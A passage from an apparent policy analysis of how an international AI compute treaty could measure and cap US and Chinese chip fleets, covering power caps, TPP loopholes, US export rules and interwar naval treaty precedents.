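A fixed pod of 128 chips would also favour the United States, because 128 B300s provide 288 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 128 950DTs provide only 70. It would interfere with permitted work too, since Huawei's published system for serving DeepSeek-R1 uses 160 of its 910C chips together to generate text. Defining the pod as 128 H100-equivalents by TPP would allow 37 B300s or 231 950DTs, which would be closer to equal in 16-bit speed. But an NVL72 already connects 72 chips through one dense copper backplane, where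 restrictions are much harder to enforce than on cables between racks. If inspectors restricted only the cables between racks, each NVL72 would stay whole, with 180 petaFLOP/s, while CloudMatrix 384 would be split into racks of 32 chips with about 24 petaFLOP/s each.

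## Capping electrical power

Every AI chip needs electricity, however its owner connects it to other chips, and a meter on a site's supply line measures the total without revealing what the chips compute. A treaty could therefore cap the megawatts that each side's AI data centres use. But the two fleets turn power into computing at very different rates. At the same power draw, a site full of Ascend 950DTs has about a quarter of the 16-bit speed of a site full of B300s.

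### From megawatts to operations

Some of a site's electricity never reaches its computers, because chillers, pumps and power equipment use it first. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* defines it as the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, a 100-megawatt site has 80 megawatts for computing. The rest of the conversion is simple:

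number of chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip)

site speed = number of chips × speed per chip

Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average PUE of 1.52, although new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. In China, new large sites must reach 1.25, and those in national computing hubs 1.2, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. Under a cap on site power, an operator that cut its PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 could run 25% more chips. Capping only the power that reaches the computing equipment would remove this advantage, but inspectors would need meters inside the building. They would also need a rule for cooling, because fans inside an air-cooled server count as computing equipment, but chillers outside a liquid-cooled server count as overhead.

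Power per chip depends on what the figure includes. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 1.4 kilowatts for the B300 alone, in the version used in Nvidia's large racks, and 2.12 kilowatts with the chip's share of the host processor, networking and cooling. Lenovo lists a design power of 135 kilowatts and a peak of up to 155 for the 72-chip rack it sells, or 1.9 and up to 2.2 kilowatts per chip, before any cooling outside the rack. Dividing a site's 100 megawatts by 1.4 kilowatts gives 71,000 chips, nearly twice as many as the site could run at peak power with a PUE of 1.25.

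### A 100-megawatt site for each fleet

The best-known comparison of the two fleets' efficiency covers last year's systems. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but is only about 1.7 times as fast, so it needs 2.5 times as much power per operation. At equal megawatts, a site using CloudMatrix's Ascend 910C chips would therefore have 40% of the Nvidia site's 16-bit speed, about 53% of its memory bandwidth and about 83% of its memory capacity.

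Newer specifications allow an update. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists the power use of the cabinet with 64 Ascend 950DTs as about 100 kilowatts. At a PUE of 1.25, a 100-megawatt site could run 800 of these cabinets, or 516 of the B300 racks at their peak draw. Nvidia publishes its own figures for a 100-megawatt site with Rubin chips. The table gives dense speeds in exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s).

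| 100-megawatt site | Chips | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (PB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 51,200 | 25 | 47 | 91 | 205 |
| Nvidia B300 | 37,200 | 93 | 186 | 557 | 297 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 40,000 | 160 | 700 | 1,400 | 800 |

The Ascend site has 27% of the B300 site's speed in BF16, 25% in FP8 and 16% in FP4, but 69% of its memory bandwidth. If the B300 racks drew their design power of 135 kilowatts instead of their peak, the B300 site could hold more of them, and the Ascend site's relative speed in BF16 would fall to 23%.

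The Ascend site has 16% of the Rubin site's speed in BF16 and 7% in FP8 and FP4. These comparisons probably overstate Nvidia's advantage. Nvidia's figures work out to 2.5 kilowatts of site power per chip, but manishklach, a personal technical site and a weak source, lists the Rubin rack at 187 or 227 kilowatts depending on its power setting, or 2.6 or 3.2 kilowatts per chip before outside cooling. At the higher setting and a PUE of 1.25, the Rubin site would hold only about 25,000 chips, and the Ascend site would have a quarter of its BF16 speed.

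The fall from 40% to 27% in BF16 appears to come mainly from Huawei's newer system being less efficient at this work than its old one. Nvidia's B300 rack is no faster in 16 bits than its GB200 rack and uses about as much power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives an earlier estimate of 559 kilowatts for CloudMatrix 384, or 0.54 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, compared with 0.31 for the 950DT cabinet. Part of the difference may come from comparing an analyst's estimate with a maker's rounded rating, and the cabinet's 16 server processors also use power. But if the figures are roughly right, a power cap would encourage Chinese operators to keep their 910Cs for 16-bit training. The 950DT is more efficient only when it can use 4-bit numbers, and then by about a tenth compared with the 910C using 8-bit integers.

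Efficiency also varies within Huawei's current range. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* describes an air-cooled server in which eight 950DTs draw up to 14.5 kilowatts. The server delivers about 25% less speed per kilowatt than the liquid-cooled cabinet, partly because its chips are a slower grade. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is more efficient. Lockwood's *ascend 910* reports that a 950PR card performs 425 trillion BF16 operations per second on less than 600 watts, which is at least 40% of the B300's speed per watt, excluding the host server from both figures.

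### Equal or weighted megawatts

China could reasonably object to an equal power cap because it would get about a quarter of the American computing capacity. It would also lose its main way of making up for weaker chips, which is to use more power. Patel and colleagues argue that a shortage of silicon, not electricity, limits China's AI industry, because the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Huawei could accept an inefficient design for CloudMatrix 384 because its customers have power to spare.

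The United States could object too, because the cap would affect its companies first. At a PUE of 1.25, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects this year would need about 3 gigawatts even if each drew as much as a 950DT. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need about 16 gigawatts at the same PUE if each drew as much as a B300. If each side could add 5 gigawatts a year, China could install everything Huawei makes, but American companies could power less than a third of Nvidia's output. Some of Nvidia's chips go to other countries anyway.

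The obvious correction is to weight each megawatt by the efficiency of the chips that use it:

counted capacity = power × agreed speed per watt

By the figures in the table, a megawatt of B300s would count as 3.7 megawatts of 950DTs in BF16, 6.1 in FP4 and 1.4 by memory bandwidth. Negotiators would have the same argument over formats and memory as with a chip rating. They could also dispute rated power, because speed per watt is a chip's rated speed divided by its rated power. Efficiency figures for Nvidia's Rubin already vary widely. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, and Nvidia's product page advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. The table implies only 1.7 times the B300's speed per watt in BF16.

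Operators can also change a chip's efficiency after the parties have agreed on it. When an operator lowers a chip's clock speed, power usually falls faster than performance, so a power cap rewards whoever can install more chips and run each one more slowly. American companies could do this more easily than Chinese ones, whose chip supply is already short.

### Capacity, peak draw and energy over a year

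"Power" in a treaty could mean three quantities. Connected capacity is the most that a site's grid connection and its own generators can supply. Peak draw is the highest power the site uses, averaged over a short interval such as 15 minutes. Annual energy is the total the site uses over a year, in megawatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site running at an average of 60% of its capacity uses 100 megawatts × 0.6 × 8,760 hours, or 525,600 megawatt-hours, a year.

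An annual energy cap would do little to prevent a short, intense training run. An operator with 200 megawatts of equipment could leave it idle for most of the year and then use the whole 525,600 megawatt-hour allowance in 110 days at full power. The United States would benefit more from this, since it has more chips to hold in reserve. A limit on peak draw would prevent such a run but would still allow any number of idle chips.

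Idling chips would not help an operator stay under a cap on connected capacity, but the cap would also count capacity that has no chips installed to use it. China asks its data centres to use 60% of their power capacity, according to Uptime Institute (2025). If a site only just met this target, the unused 40% would still count against China's allowance. Chinese operators could give up spare grid connections, which would make the cap fairer but leave them less capacity for handling failures and growth.

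Operators in both countries can buy batteries, which can hide a short peak from the grid meter by charging when demand is low and supplying the site when it is high. Batteries can't hide a training run, because concealing an extra 20 megawatts for 30 days would take 14,400 megawatt-hours of storage, which the operator would still have to charge beforehand. They are therefore a problem mainly for a rule based on peak draw over minutes or hours.

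On-site generation is a more serious problem because its electricity bypasses the utility's meter. Energy Connects' *Rystad* reports that some Chinese data centres generate power on site or connect directly to wind and solar farms. American operators can do the same with gas turbines. A cap based on utility records would miss this supply in either country, so inspectors should measure power where it enters the computing halls, after all the sources join.

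A cap on a site's total power would only loosely limit AI computing at sites that also run other workloads. Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use 31% of data-centre electricity worldwide this year. At the average PUE of 1.52, all the computing equipment together would use about 66%, and cooling and other overhead would use the rest. An operator with that mix could replace its ordinary equipment with AI servers and roughly double its AI computing without drawing more power. Large cloud companies in both countries could do this. A cap on AI power alone would avoid the problem, but it would require separate meters for the AI halls and inspections to confirm what each circuit supplies.

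### Testing a declaration against the meter

Power is more useful for checking a declaration than as the unit of the cap. Inspectors would still count and rate the chips, and then calculate how much electricity the declared chips could use:

expected draw = declared chips × power per chip × PUE

Suppose a new American site declares 10,000 B300s and nothing else, but its meter shows an average draw of 40 megawatts over a month, about what 15,000 busy B300s would draw. The declared chips would need 22.5 megawatts at the rack's design power and a PUE of 1.2, or 28 megawatts at the rack's peak power and a PUE of 1.3. Even if every declared chip ran at its peak all month, the site would need a PUE of about 1.86 to reach 40 megawatts, which is far worse than the industry average.

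Inspectors could check the cooling explanation by metering the chillers. The operator might instead say that the extra power went to ordinary servers it had failed to declare. At a PUE of 1.25, those servers would have to draw more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could ask to see them. If neither explanation was right, the site would probably have thousands of undeclared chips. The reading alone would not prove this, but it would justify a full count.

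A smaller understatement could go undetected. If the site had 12,000 chips running at the rack's design power with a PUE of 1.2, it would draw 27 megawatts, which is within the range for a site that actually had 10,000. By the same calculation, an operator could run up to about 24% more chips than it declared without exceeding that range. Metering the computing equipment directly would take PUE out of the calculation and reduce that margin to about 15%.

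The test also covers only chips that are running. The operator could switch off 5,000 of its 15,000 B300s, or run them all more slowly, and the meter reading would still match its declaration. A matching reading therefore shows the most computing the site could have done that month, but not how many chips it owns.

Inspectors also couldn't detect a false chip type from the meter. A site with 10,000 950DTs would draw about 19.5 megawatts at a PUE of 1.25. The same power could run about 7,300 B300s, which together have 3.7 times the BF16 speed. This matters especially for Chinese sites, many of which already use Nvidia chips. Inspectors who don't trust the declared type can assume the site uses the most efficient chip available. By Nvidia's figures for Rubin, 19.5 megawatts could support at most 31 exaFLOP/s in BF16, more than six times what the declared 950DTs could deliver. That ceiling is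 too loose for setting an allowance, but it holds for any mix of current chips no more efficient than Rubin.

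## Finding and closing the loopholes in a unit

An operator under a power cap can get more computation from the same power by installing more chips and running them more slowly, and every other unit has similar loopholes. American export rules provide the best record of how companies use them. Each time officials published a definition, Nvidia designed chips that could still be sold legally. It made the A800 and H800 with slower chip-to-chip links to stay under a threshold, and later designed the H20.

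### Testing a unit before signing

Negotiators can look for loopholes by taking a chip already in production and going through each quantity that enters its score. For each one, they ask what a designer would change to lower the score while keeping the chip useful. They then calculate the gain for a particular job:

gain = share of useful work kept ÷ share of score kept

If an altered chip does 90% of the original's work but has only 45% of its score, the gain is 2. A fleet of altered chips could do twice as much work as a fleet of originals under the same cap.

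The change also has a price, defined as the cost of doing the same work with the altered chips divided by the cost with the originals. The cost with the altered chips includes any extra silicon, memory, packaging, power and engineering. In an ordinary market, few customers would pay 50% more for the same work. But an operator at its ceiling can't legally add ordinary chips, so it might accept a price of 2 or 3. A loophole needs closing if its gain is well above 1 and a state or large company could afford it.

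Both figures depend on the workload. Under a TPP cap, the H20's gain is about eight for inference. But in training limited by arithmetic speed, it does 15% of the H100's work and has 15% of its score, so its gain is 1.

### Arguable formats

The American rule of October 2022 multiplied operations per second by bit length but didn't define an operation. Companies objected that this was ambiguous, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with the current TPP formula. A multiplication followed by an addition now counts as two operations, and the bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication.

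A unit that multiplies operations per second by bit length must specify which bit length to use, because chips often multiply short numbers and add up the results in longer ones. Nvidia's RTX 4080 gaming card performs 320 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs and 16-bit sums. It scores 2,560 if the input length is used and 5,120 if the sum length is used, which puts it on either side of the US export rule's main threshold of 4,800. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, thought some readers might use the higher figure, although the rule's text supports the lower one.

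Negotiators could still argue over how many bits to count for formats with shared scaling factors. In NVFP4, 16 four-bit numbers share an 8-bit factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. At 4.5 bits, the B300's TPP would be 60,750 instead of 54,000, and it would count as 6.9 Ascend 950DTs instead of 6.2. American negotiators could argue in return that HiF8 should count as more than 8 bits, since Huawei describes it as nearly as precise as FP16. Counting it as 16 bits would raise the 950DT's rating from 8,752 to about 16,500.

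A treaty should list every number format and assign each an agreed bit length. Until the parties agree on a length for a new format, they could give it that of the next longer format on the list, so a 6-bit format would count as 8-bit. This would temporarily discourage useful new formats.

An agreed list would leave a larger loophole open. TPP uses only a chip's best-scoring format, and the B300 gets its high rating from very fast FP4. If Nvidia slowed the chip's FP4 arithmetic from 13,500 to 9,000 trillion operations per second, its rating would fall by a third, to 36,000, but its BF16 and FP8 speeds would stay the same. A cap equal to a million B300s would then allow 1.5 million of the slower version. That fleet would match the original's total FP4 speed and have 50% more BF16 speed, FP8 speed, memory and memory bandwidth.

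For FP8 training, this change has a gain of 1.5, and the work costs no more per operation. The loophole favours the United States, because Huawei would gain much less from the same change. The 950DT scores highest in BF16, and slowing its BF16 arithmetic would lower its rating by only about 5%, to the 8,272 it scores in FP8.

Averaging a chip's scores in BF16, FP8 and FP4 would close most of this loophole. The B300 would score 42,000 and the slowed version 36,000, which would reduce the gain for FP8 training to a factor of about 1.17. But the parties would have to agree on how to weight each format and how to score a chip like the 910C, which supports neither FP8 nor FP4.

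### Sparse speeds

Some Nvidia chips can skip two of every four numbers when those two are zero, which doubles the advertised speed in BF16 and FP8. TPP leaves out this extra speed. That is sensible because the chip never performs the skipped multiplications, and a developer benefits only if half of the model's numbers can be zero without making the model worse.

Counting sparse speeds would raise the B300's rating to 72,000. If the 950DT gained nothing from sparsity, one B300 would then count as 8.2 of them. The choice between sparse and dense speeds also affected how the United States treated the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second, a sparse 16-bit figure that would give a TPP of 4,736. The dense figure gives 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400 in the 2023 rule.

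Counting only dense speed creates another loophole. A designer could build a chip with modest dense speed and a sparse mode that runs eight times as fast when seven of every eight numbers are zero. If developers learned to train models that way, the cap would leave out most of the chip's capacity. Nvidia would have a head start because it already sells chips with a sparse mode.

The treaty could rate a chip at its dense speed or half its fastest sparse speed, whichever is higher. Nvidia's current chips would keep their ratings, since their sparse modes are at most twice as fast as their dense modes, but the hypothetical chip would be rated at four times its dense speed. That full rating would count against its owner's allowance even if nobody had yet found a way to use the fast mode.

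### Many small chips

A per-chip limit encourages makers to sell several small chips instead of one large one. The 950DT's two dies have a combined TPP of 8,752. If Huawei packaged them separately, each would score 4,376, below the American threshold of 4,800. Nvidia would have to split a B300 into twelve chips to get each one below the threshold. Huawei also has more experience joining thousands of slower chips, so it is better placed to exploit this loophole.

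The United States responded in October 2023 with a second test, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in mm²)

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 on about 815 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 3,956, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* said the test was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds". For data-centre chips, the rule set these limits on exports to China:

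| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| None under this rule | anything else | anything else |

CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold for data-centre chips to 1,600 but realised that this alone would also catch discontinued products and gaming cards. They added a density measure to separate newer, more efficient chips from old ones. The rule also counts together all the dies in a package and all the packages on a circuit board. A maker could still split an H100 into ten chips with a TPP of 1,582 each, below every limit, but would have to put them on separate boards, where they would probably exchange data more slowly.

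### Lowering density with extra silicon

The density test depends on which silicon counts as area. The rule includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that factories generally use at 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, on-chip caches count but separate stacks of memory don't. The formula divides performance by the whole area of a die, so a designer can lower the density by adding cache, reducing the clock speed or leaving circuits idle.

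A week after the government announced the rule, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not design around it, even by adding blank silicon. About two weeks later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three chips, the H20, L20 and L2, that fell just inside the limits. According to Wccftech, the H20 has a density of 2.9 and uses the same die as the H100. Nvidia kept the whole die but cut its rated speed by 85%, which put the H20 1.3% below the TPP threshold of 2,400 and 9% below the density threshold of 3.2.

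This wastes more silicon when the chip design is more advanced. A chip with a TPP of just under 2,400 needs 750 mm² of logic to stay below a density of 3.2. At the B300's density of 32, the same speed takes only about 75 mm², so an American designer would use ten times as much silicon as necessary. At the 950DT's density of 11, a Chinese designer would use 3.4 times as much as necessary, but advanced silicon is scarcer in China. Both sides could use some of the extra area for cache, which can help a chip run closer to its peak.

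The test also burdens companies that aren't trying to avoid it. It restricted Nvidia's small L4 chip, which Patel and colleagues thought even the strongest supporters of export controls didn't want to block. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) warned that some exporters might have to calculate density for thousands of products, using die data that their suppliers were reluctant to share. Under a treaty, inspectors would need the same data from a rival country's chipmakers.

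### Speed switched off at sale

A bare die can have a higher TPP than the chip a customer buys, because makers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging. If the maker can reverse the reduction, a country could declare slow chips and speed them up after inspection. Suppose Nvidia slowed the B300's FP4 arithmetic only in software, and American operators filled their allowance with 1.5 million of these chips. Removing the software limit would then put the fleet 50% over the cap.

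The 2023 rule rates a chip at its highest theoretical speed, which is assumed to be the highest speed its maker advertises. That works reasonably well for exports, because makers want customers to know how fast their chips are. Under a cap, customers would prefer chips with low ratings, and a maker could lower a chip's rating by advertising a low clock speed.

The treaty should therefore treat slowed number formats like disabled cores, and lower a chip's rating only if the maker has made the change permanent. Nvidia could probably exploit a weaker rule more easily than Huawei, whose poor yields mean that more of its disabled cores are likely to be faulty. Under the stricter rule, a maker that accepted a lower rating for disabled cores could not enable working ones later, even for legitimate reasons. The treaty should also rate each chip at the highest clock speed a laboratory can sustain,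 whatever speed the maker advertises. The laboratory would need agreed limits on power and cooling, since both affect that speed.

### Gaming cards and other labels

Under the 2023 rule, a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. Exporters need only give advance notice to ship faster chips of this kind, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, to China. According to CSET, officials judge a chip's purpose from features such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections and from public material such as press releases and data sheets.

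A maker could therefore leave out the socket and advertise the card to gamers, and AI companies could still buy it. The card would have slower links and usually slower memory, but these matter less for reading prompts than for training a large model. A million uncounted cards with a TPP just under 4,800 would add about 300,000 H100-equivalents to a fleet.

Exemptions for particular equipment or uses create similar loopholes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules do not classify routers, network security appliances or DNA sequencers as computers. In November 2026, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* restricted foreign data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, but it exempted the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, even though operators can use the same chips to train language models. Nvidia is better placed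 to label its chips as gaming products, and Huawei, a major maker of telecoms equipment, to label its chips as networking products.

A treaty could treat every chip above a certain speed as an AI chip unless its owner proves otherwise. American rules already make chip factories presume that certain advanced logic chips are for data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption. The treaty could also count any processor in a data centre, whatever its label. Either rule would add paperwork for ordinary products, and inspectors would have to check that large stocks of gaming cards stayed out of data centres.

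### Capping a state's total

If the cap applies to a state's total TPP, splitting chips does not help a state evade it, because ten chips with a tenth of an H100's TPP each still count as one H100. The parties would not need a density test either.

Recent American rules limit both individual chips and total shipments. For sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. If Nvidia split the B300 into three equal chips, each would meet both conditions. But the same rule also limits the total TPP that exporters may ship, and the TPP of all three chips would count towards that total.

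The November rule requires a licence if a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Morrison Foerster explains that this threshold also applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing connected chips among several buildings.

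A cap on totals still needs a rule for small chips. If the treaty ignored every chip with a TPP below 1,600, a country could replace each H100 with ten chips a tenth as powerful, and none of them would count toward the cap. Adding up all the processors in each server would close this loophole, but inspectors would have to record many ordinary processors that contribute little to AI.

Formats, sparse modes, disabled circuits and exempt labels remain problems under a cap on total compute, and some become more valuable to exploit. For example, cutting the B300's rating from 54,000 to 36,000 would let an operator keep 50% more chips under such a cap, but would be pointless under a limit of 4,800 per chip because both ratings exceed it.

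## Combining several limits in one cap

An operator under a TPP cap benefits from slowing a B300's 4-bit arithmetic because the chip keeps its memory, its links and its speed in longer number formats, and the cap counts none of these. A treaty can close gaps like this by limiting several quantities at once. For each unit, the table shows how many top-grade Ascend 950DTs count as one B300 and what an operator would improve instead if that unit were capped.

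| Unit | 950DTs per B300 | What an operator would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Link bandwidth | 0.9 | speed and memory of each chip |
| Number of chips | 1.0 | size and speed of each chip |
| Site power | 1.4 | operations per watt |
| Wafers | 1.9 to 3.7 | factory yield, transistor density |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | arithmetic speed |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 | arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth |
| Die area | 2.1 | transistor density, clock speed |
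| Die area × transistor density | 2.6 | chip design, clock speed |
| BF16 speed | 4.1 | speed in shorter formats, memory |
| FP8 speed | 4.4 | 4-bit speed, memory |
| TPP | 6.2 | memory, links |
| FP4 speed | 6.7 | speed in longer formats, memory |

The wafer rate depends on how many defects SMIC's factories produce, and the power rate uses the versions of both chips that go into large racks. Training operations have no rate because a cap on them counts work, not hardware.

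A cap equal to a million B300s would therefore let China keep between 900,000 and 6.7 million 950DTs, depending on the unit. No single unit is neutral between the two chips, and each creates an incentive to invest in whatever it doesn't measure.

### Ceilings, triggers and indices

Negotiators can combine limits in three ways. They can set separate ceilings and require each state to stay under all of them. They can define a trigger, so that a chip or cluster falls under the treaty's rules once it exceeds any one threshold. Or they can add the quantities together in a weighted index and cap the total. With TPP and memory bandwidth as the two quantities, the formulas are:

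separate ceilings: total TPP ≤ *A* and total bandwidth ≤ *B*

trigger: covered if TPP > *a* or bandwidth > *b*

weighted index: *u* × total TPP + *v* × total bandwidth ≤ *C*

Exceeding any one limit is enough to breach a ceiling or set off a trigger. A ceiling forbids the excess, while a trigger usually imposes a duty such as monitoring. The word "or" in the trigger matters because a rule that applies only when every limit is exceeded can be avoided by staying under one of them. The American rule of October 2022 covered only chips that exceeded both its thresholds, and Nvidia escaped it by cutting link speed alone.

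Suppose the ceilings on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth are each set at the total for one million B300s, which is 54 billion TPP and 8 million TB/s. The index weights the two quantities equally, with each measured relative to a B300. Each state then picks the fleet that gives it the most of one quantity, whether or not its factories could supply that fleet. China uses only Huawei chips. The percentages are relative to one million B300s.

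| Rule | Aim | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP ceiling only | most bandwidth | 3.4 million H200s, 205% | 6.2 million 950DTs, 309% |
| Bandwidth ceiling only | most TPP | 417,000 Rubins, 108% | 5.0 million 950PRs, 72% |
| Both ceilings | most bandwidth | 1 million B300s, 100% | 2.0 million 950DTs, 100% |
| Both ceilings | most TPP | 1 million B300s, 100% | 5.0 million 950PRs, 72% |
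| Index | most bandwidth | 2.2 million H200s, 134% | 3.0 million 950DTs, 151% |
| Index | most TPP | 401,000 Rubins, 104% | 5.8 million 950PRs, 84% |

Under a TPP ceiling alone, both sides could collect far more memory bandwidth than the negotiators intended. Adding a bandwidth ceiling prevents that, but it holds China to 72% of the American TPP, because all of Huawei's chips reach the bandwidth ceiling before the TPP ceiling. The index restricts China less and lets both sides specialise.

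The rules also favor different chip designs. Suppose Nvidia doubled the B300's arithmetic speed and left its memory unchanged. Under a bandwidth ceiling alone, American operators could double their arithmetic by replacing every chip. Under both ceilings, they could have only half as many chips, giving them the same arithmetic as before and half the bandwidth. Under the index, they could have two thirds as many, giving them 133% of their original arithmetic and 67% of their original bandwidth.

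### MIRI's covered chip cluster

Among draft treaties, MIRI's has the most complete trigger. Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which is a total of more than 253,184 TPP or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Covered clusters must be in a monitored facility. Chips can count as one cluster because of their location, their links or how their owner uses them. The definition covers, for example, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building or a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips.

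The draft requires monitoring of chips that together exceed a threshold if an owner could set them up to train or run AI systems, even if they are labeled as gaming chips. It doesn't try to draw a sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

The computing threshold is ambiguous because Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,824. The two measures agree for an H100 but not for a chip with very fast 4-bit arithmetic. An owner could keep seven B300s without monitoring under the FP16 measure, but only four under TPP. The memory limit also allows four, so the choice of measure makes no difference for the B300. It does matter for Rubin, because the FP16 measure allows three chips and TPP allows one.

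An owner who wanted the most 16-bit speed without monitoring would choose older chips, since 16 H100s outperform four B300s and ten 910Cs outperform eight 950DTs. An owner of 950DTs would do better with the 96 GB version, which has less memory per chip. The cluster would then reach the memory limit at 13 chips instead of eight, raising its 16-bit speed from 4.4 to 6.3 petaFLOP/s even though each chip is slower.

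### The American rule of January 2026

The clearest combination of limits already in force is in an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, and it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 is at about three quarters of each numerical limit. IAPS explains that memory bandwidth affects how large a model developers can train and how efficiently they can use their chips, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

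The second condition blocks the method Nvidia used for the H20. If Nvidia cut the B300's TPP from 54,000 to 20,000 and kept its memory, the chip would pass on arithmetic, but its 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would still be too high. The definition counts all of a chip's memory, whether stacked in the package or mounted beside it, so switching memory types wouldn't avoid the limit either.

The rule caps the quantity of each product at half of that product's American shipments since launch, measured in total TPP. It needs no separate bandwidth limit, because every unit of a product has the same ratio of bandwidth to TPP. A fleet-wide cap would need one, because operators can change the fleet's ratio by changing the mix of products.

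The laboratory that tests samples before export checks memory and links as well as TPP. It must have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller, and the bureau can revoke its status at any time. Officials can enforce this testing better than any other part of the rule. IAPS points out that once the chips are in China, officials have almost no leverage over the other conditions, such as who uses the chips remotely.

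*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates how many chips the quantity limit allows. It assumes that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so China could buy up to 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X, the only other chip CNAS expects the government to approve, brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS calls this about twice China's own production for 2026, but by Epoch AI's newer and higher estimate of Huawei's output, it is about equal to a year of Ascend chip production.

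Shipments have been far below the limit. A US commerce official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026), each company is understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. The rule is a good model for wording a two-part limit, but there is no evidence yet of how companies behave when the quantity limit constrains them.

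Congress is considering a stricter trigger. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require a licence to export a chip to China if the chip exceeded any one of several thresholds. These include a TPP of 4,800 (lower for chips with high performance density), memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, link bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, and combined memory and link bandwidth of 1,700 GB/s. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) uses the same definitions.

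The combined limit adds memory bandwidth and link bandwidth into a small index. A chip with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,000 GB/s of link bandwidth would pass both separate limits but fail the combined one, so a designer can't comply by keeping each bandwidth just below its own threshold. The sum gives a gigabyte per second of link bandwidth the same weight as one of memory bandwidth, which is simple, though the two don't contribute equally to any particular job.

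### What shipbuilders did within their limits

Naval negotiators between the world wars limited the size of ships, the calibre of their guns and the total tonnage of fleets. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), signed in Washington, limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan to 315,000. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had their own totals and limits.

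Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty set no total for them. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes the resulting competition in "treaty cruisers" built to both limits, and another in submarines, which had no limits of their own. France and Japan in particular used these types to make up for their smaller allowances of capital ships.

The definitions had gaps too. A ship became a capital ship if it exceeded either 10,000 tons or 8-inch guns, which is the same kind of trigger as MIRI's. An aircraft carrier, however, counted as one only above 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller carriers outside the carrier total. *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, closed that gap by defining carriers "whatever its displacement". It also added totals for the other types:

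| Limit for the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Number of those cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

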